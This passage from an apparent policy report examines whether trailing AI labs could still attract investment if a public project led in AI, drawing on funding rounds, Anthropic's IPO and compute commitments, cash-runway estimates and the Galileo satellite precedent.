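| Moonshot | December 2025 | About $500 million (reported) | $4.3 billion | Among the best open-weight developers; Chinese labs trailed by seven months on average |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 8 January 2026 | About $560 million | Listed in Hong Kong | Same Chinese average |
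| MiniMax | 9 January 2026 | About $620 million | Listed in Hong Kong | Same Chinese average |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion (reported) | Had led several benchmarks in July 2025, but OpenAI and Google had since moved ahead |

Three of these labs had no frontier model that outsiders could test, so nobody could say how many months behind they were, and their investors were betting on the founders. Suppliers were also prominent investors. Nvidia took part in the rounds of Mistral, Reflection, Thinking Machines and xAI, and the chip-equipment maker ASML provided most of Mistral's money.

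Trailing labs can evidently raise money, but most have not raised enough to match the leaders. Excluding xAI, the rounds total about $9.7 billion, slightly less than Anthropic spent on computing between July and September 2026. Reflection's $2 billion would cover only 13 months of the payments it later agreed to make to SpaceX for processors.

These investors also had reason to think the leaders could be caught, because the typical leader since early 2024 had stayed ahead for only about seven weeks. The year after GPT-4's release in March 2023 is a better test, because no other lab had a better model in that time. That year, Inflection raised $1.3 billion, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google promised it up to $2 billion. Inflection's backers did poorly, but Anthropic's did extraordinarily well. Investors who remember Spark's stake in Anthropic growing more than ninetyfold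 will be slow to give up on a lab because it is a year behind.

### How markets have reacted

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. Investors feared that labs would need fewer chips if a strong model could be trained cheaply. Private funding held up much better. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in early March, and at the end of that month OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.

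Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing*, and in November they paid a price that implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Kimi K3 came out between those dates, in July, and brought open-weight models to within about four months of the frontier. A strong free model therefore didn't stop investors from paying more for a leading private lab. But Anthropic's revenue also rose a great deal in those months, so we can't tell from the increase how Kimi K3 affected the valuation.

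CNA's *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* reports that investors had expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, but that some were discussing $1.5 trillion after the company presented its third-quarter results on 14 October. Some were disappointed by the slower revenue growth, and investors were also worried about the cost of financing AI in general. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to Anthropic's models having been less useful than its rivals' for a while. If he is right, the lower valuation is partly a result of falling behind. He also notes that prediction-market estimates fell by only about 4% on the news, because traders already knew about the weaker models.

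Freedom Bunker's *Is Anthropic About To Delay The Biggest IPO Ever?* (2026), which relays reports from the Wall Street Journal and Reuters, describes a market-wide selloff after the US midterm elections in early November, when investors began to expect more limits on data centres. Large backers pushed for a valuation below $1.5 trillion, and one suggested it could end up closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78.

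It sold them on 18 November for more than that, at $83 each. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company also increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. But Will Hobbs, an investment manager quoted in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), thought the price too high given the "many unknowns surrounding moats", meaning whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers.

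The shares swung widely after that. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. It puts the company's value on the later date at $1.63 trillion, probably using a narrower count of shares than the one behind the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering. Using the offering's count, the company was worth about $2.2 trillion, more than investors had expected before October.

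OpenAI found it harder to raise money that autumn, although its models had been doing well. Freedom Bunker reports that by early November the company had secured only $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted and had lowered its asking valuation from $1.4 trillion to about $1.25 trillion. Investors' general mood about AI may therefore have mattered more than which lab was ahead. A government should be careful not to credit its project with a fall in private funding that affects every AI company.

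A lower valuation makes money more expensive without necessarily cutting it off. The share of the company that new investors receive is:

share sold = new money / value of the company once it has the money

A lab worth $1.5 trillion has to sell a 5.3% stake to raise $80 billion. The stake rises to 8% at a valuation of $1 trillion and to about 27% at $300 billion. Investors stop funding a lab only when they think that, even with their money in its account, it would be worth less than the amount they put in. Anthropic would still be far from that point after a very large fall in its valuation.

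### Adding up Anthropic's contracts

Because Anthropic had to publish its finances before selling shares, outsiders can estimate how long it could continue without new investors. They first need to know how much it has promised to pay for computing. Reported totals range from $417 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they include different things.

| Reported total | Date | What it counts |
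|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Early 2026 | Long-term agreements with computing suppliers |
| $518 billion | September 2026 | Deals with six partners, including one that Anthropic can largely cancel |
| $782–807 billion | October 2026 | An outside sum of the deals named in the public filing, including estimates |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November 2026 | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |

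Business Standard dates the $417 billion to early 2026, while UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), citing Fortune, dates it to the end of 2025. Early 2026 is more plausible because the large Google and Amazon commitments only began that spring.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* breaks down the September total. Anthropic owed Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom about $414 billion, close enough to $417 billion that the two figures probably cover mostly the same contracts. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. The $414 billion is 80% of $518 billion, which explains the statement in the prospectus that about 80% of the total was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic will spend the money over a decade. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging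 costs* (2026) mistakenly puts all of it in the coming year.

Tom's Hardware calculated the October total of roughly $800 billion. By then the xAI deal, now with its parent SpaceX, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, and the Microsoft deal to $44.9 billion. Two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, added about $86 billion. The total also includes an estimated $125 to $150 billion for Google chips that will arrive from 2028.

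Anthropic's figure leaves out those future Google chips and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed price. Without them, the deals named in the filing come to about $644 billion, so some $250 billion must come from other contracts. These are probably long data centre leases, since payments continue until 2045 and the named deals end by 2036. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a slightly later total of $900.9 billion. The date of each payment matters more than the total for judging how long a lab can last. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that just over $70 billion falls due within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030.

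### How long the money would last

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, up from $20 billion nine months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The share offering and the sale to the seven partners could bring in up to $118 billion more, for a total of about $250 billion.

Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 overstates how fast it uses up money. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can convert into shares. These agreements became more valuable as the company did, but Anthropic did not pay that sum to anyone. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

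The danger comes later, when the contracts become more expensive. If Anthropic pays $70 billion in the first year and the remaining $380 billion evenly until the end of 2030, its bill will rise to about $117 billion a year after the first year. Annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, and annualized costs other than computing were about $22 billion, excluding a non-cash charge for donations. The next table shows roughly how long the money would last from October 2026 if nobody invested again. It assumes that marketing costs and partner fees shrink along with revenue.

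| Revenue | With the money from the share sales | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Falls by half at once | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| Falls to zero at once | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |

If a public project took half of Anthropic's revenue tomorrow, the company would therefore run out of money in about autumn 2029. The share sales alone delayed that date by more than a year. In the first row, Anthropic might never run out, because its known payments fall to an average of about $30 billion a year after 2030, which its revenue would cover.

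The estimate is rough because computing bills will not rise this evenly, and Anthropic would probably sign more contracts if it kept growing. Anthropic could last longer by ending the SpaceX deal, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Anthropic's customers can leave much faster than it can drop its suppliers. The Korea Times reports that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a public project that won over a handful of them could noticeably reduce Anthropic's revenue.

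### Why contracts can keep a lab training

When a lab has to pay for processors anyway, using them for training costs it only the rent it could get for them. Suppose that $5 billion of the $6 billion cost of a new model pays for computing the lab has already contracted to buy, and that the lab could rent this computing out for 40% of what it pays. Training then costs it $2 billion in lost rent and $1 billion in other expenses. If the public project releases an equal model immediately, the lab still expects $2.4 billion from sales, as in the earlier training example, which leaves it $0.6 billion short. With a prize of $100 billion for overtaking the project, training is worthwhile if the lab's chance of doing so is above 0.6%, compared with 3.6% without the contracts.

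Specialised chips strengthen this effect because they are harder to rent out. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) quotes a credit analyst who considers Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases through Broadcom, riskier in this respect than Nvidia's processors because fewer customers can use them.

Some contracts even provide money when other investors won't. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can pay part of its rent to Broadcom with up to $42 billion in notes that Broadcom may later convert into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at a 15% discount to the market price. These terms are harsh, but they would let Anthropic keep its machines even if its revenue fell short. Broadcom has also guaranteed part of the debt for a separate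 chip purchase financed by banks and the investment firm Blackstone. It could owe up to $43 billion under that guarantee, so it would have a strong reason to help Anthropic avoid default.

If a lab's income collapsed and its cash ran out, the fixed payments in these contracts would push it into bankruptcy sooner than flexible ones would. Creditors would then decide whether to continue training, sell the company or take back the machines.

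A public project could shorten this period by taking over some of the contracts. It would get processors it needs anyway, and the lab would no longer have machines it might as well use for training. A government reluctant to rescue a private company should compare the price of taking over the contracts with the cost of staying ahead for another three years.

### When the leader is a government

Trailing labs would probably be less resilient against a public leader than evidence from private races suggests. A private leader has to make money eventually, so its prices stay high enough for other labs to compete. Serving customers takes only about 15% of Anthropic's revenue, so a government with an equally good model that cost the same to run could charge about 15 cents for what Anthropic sells for a dollar. It could keep doing this for as long as taxpayers paid for the training.

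Investors in a trailing private lab also know that a larger company may buy it if it fails. Suppose a fund invests $100 million for a 10% chance of $800 million, and expects to get $30 million back otherwise, when another company takes over the staff. Its average return is $107 million. If it expects nothing back after a failure, the average falls to $80 million, less than it put in, so it should not invest. Microsoft's payment to Inflection's backers in 2024 was a rescue of this kind. A public project in the lead might lack the legal power or political will to do the same. Google or Microsoft still could, and either might pay more than usual if it needed the researchers to catch up with the public project.

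Other features of a public leader give investors reasons to keep funding trailing labs. Governments change at elections, and a ten-year venture fund will usually outlast at least one government. A government may also refuse access to foreigners or to companies in certain industries, which leaves those customers to the private labs. Finally, it may hire a trailing lab to do part of the work. That lab's backers might then earn a steady return on public contracts, and this prospect could attract money to labs that have no other hope of catching up. MacAskill's plan would give investors this reason to stay, because the project would hire at least one leading company.

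### Galileo and free GPS

Europe has sought private investment in a business whose main competitor was a free public service. GPS, the American military's satellite navigation system, became fully operational in 1995, and the United States let civilians everywhere use its basic signal without charge. The military deliberately made that signal less accurate until May 2000, when errors fell from up to 100 metres to around 10 or 20.

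European governments wanted their own satellite navigation system because the United States could switch GPS off or degrade it in a conflict. In 2002 the EU's transport ministers approved Galileo. The EU and the European Space Agency would pay about €1.1 billion to develop and test the system. Building the full network of 30 satellites would cost about €2.1 billion more. Private companies were to provide two-thirds of this in return for running Galileo for about 20 years.

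The basic signal would be free, as it is with GPS. The operator would earn money from more precise or more reliable signals, from an encrypted service for governments and from fees on receivers. Early studies had predicted a large market.

Two groups of companies competed for the contract. In 2005 they combined their bids, which left the EU no one else to negotiate with. The combined group eventually had eight members, including the aerospace companies EADS, Thales and Finmeccanica and the satellite operator Inmarsat.

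The talks stalled over who would bear the risks. The companies didn't want to depend on revenue from customers who could already use GPS for free. They also wouldn't take responsibility for satellites designed largely under the European Space Agency's direction, or for claims if a faulty signal caused an accident. They disagreed among themselves about how to share the work. Governments would have had to guarantee so much of the income that private financing would have lost most of its purpose.

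In May 2007 the European Commission recommended ending the negotiations, and the transport ministers agreed in June. That November the EU decided to pay for the whole network itself. It set aside €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013, partly from unspent money in its farm budget. The European Court of Auditors later judged that the original partnership had been poorly prepared and unrealistic.

Companies continued to work on Galileo, but as contractors. In 2010 the German manufacturer OHB won the first order for 14 satellites, and a public customer paid for them whether or not anyone subscribed to a service. Galileo's first services began in December 2016. The EU gave up its plan to charge for the most precise signal, which has been free since January 2023.

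Private investors were reluctant to fund Galileo, even though it promised better accuracy than GPS, because GPS was free and few users would have paid for the improvement. Existing AI labs are in a stronger position because they already have customers, many of whom pay a high price for better models, while Galileo's backers had to spend billions before earning anything. Galileo more closely resembles a new lab that needs several billion dollars for its first model and would sell to people already satisfied with the public model.

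Galileo also shows that competition can continue after a free public leader drives away private investors. European governments replaced those investors because they wanted a system that Washington couldn't control. If an American public project led in AI and restricted foreign access, other governments would have the same reason to fund the labs that private investors had abandoned.

### Evidence a government could collect now

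No public project leads in AI yet, so nobody can directly observe how investors would treat its rivals. But a government can watch how investors respond as a public lead becomes more likely. The leading independent labs had no share price until 2026. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can compare its share price with those of Zhipu, MiniMax and the chip makers on days when a large public project wins funding or releases a strong model.

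If the labs' shares fell while chip makers' held steady or rose, investors would probably be expecting the project to take customers from the labs and buy its own chips. If all of them fell together, the more likely explanation would be a general loss of confidence in AI. Anthropic's shares reached a record high the day after seven countries launched EFAI. But EFAI's budget was probably too small to worry Anthropic's shareholders, so the record is weak evidence of how they would react to a project that could take the lead.

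To judge whether a trailing lab could raise its next round of money, a government should follow the terms the lab accepts, because share prices can't show this. It would be a warning sign if investors demanded a larger stake for the same sum, lenders wanted more collateral, or suppliers stopped offering credit. New long-term computing contracts would be an encouraging sign, because a lab that expected to stop training would avoid signing them.

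A government could also ask investors about a specific case, such as how much they would pay for a stake in a particular lab if a public model were eight months ahead and sold at cost. If it also asked about a private leader with the same advantage, the difference between the two prices would help estimate how much public ownership itself matters. Investors may exaggerate their fears if they think this will stop the project, so their actual investments deserve more weight than their answers.

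The government should decide in advance what would count as a loss of funding. A reasonable test is whether at least two trailing labs fail to raise the money for their next model within a year, while chip makers and cloud companies can still raise money on normal terms. It would not count if a lab raised the full amount at a lower valuation, or if it failed to raise money but still had enough cash for several more models, as Anthropic does.
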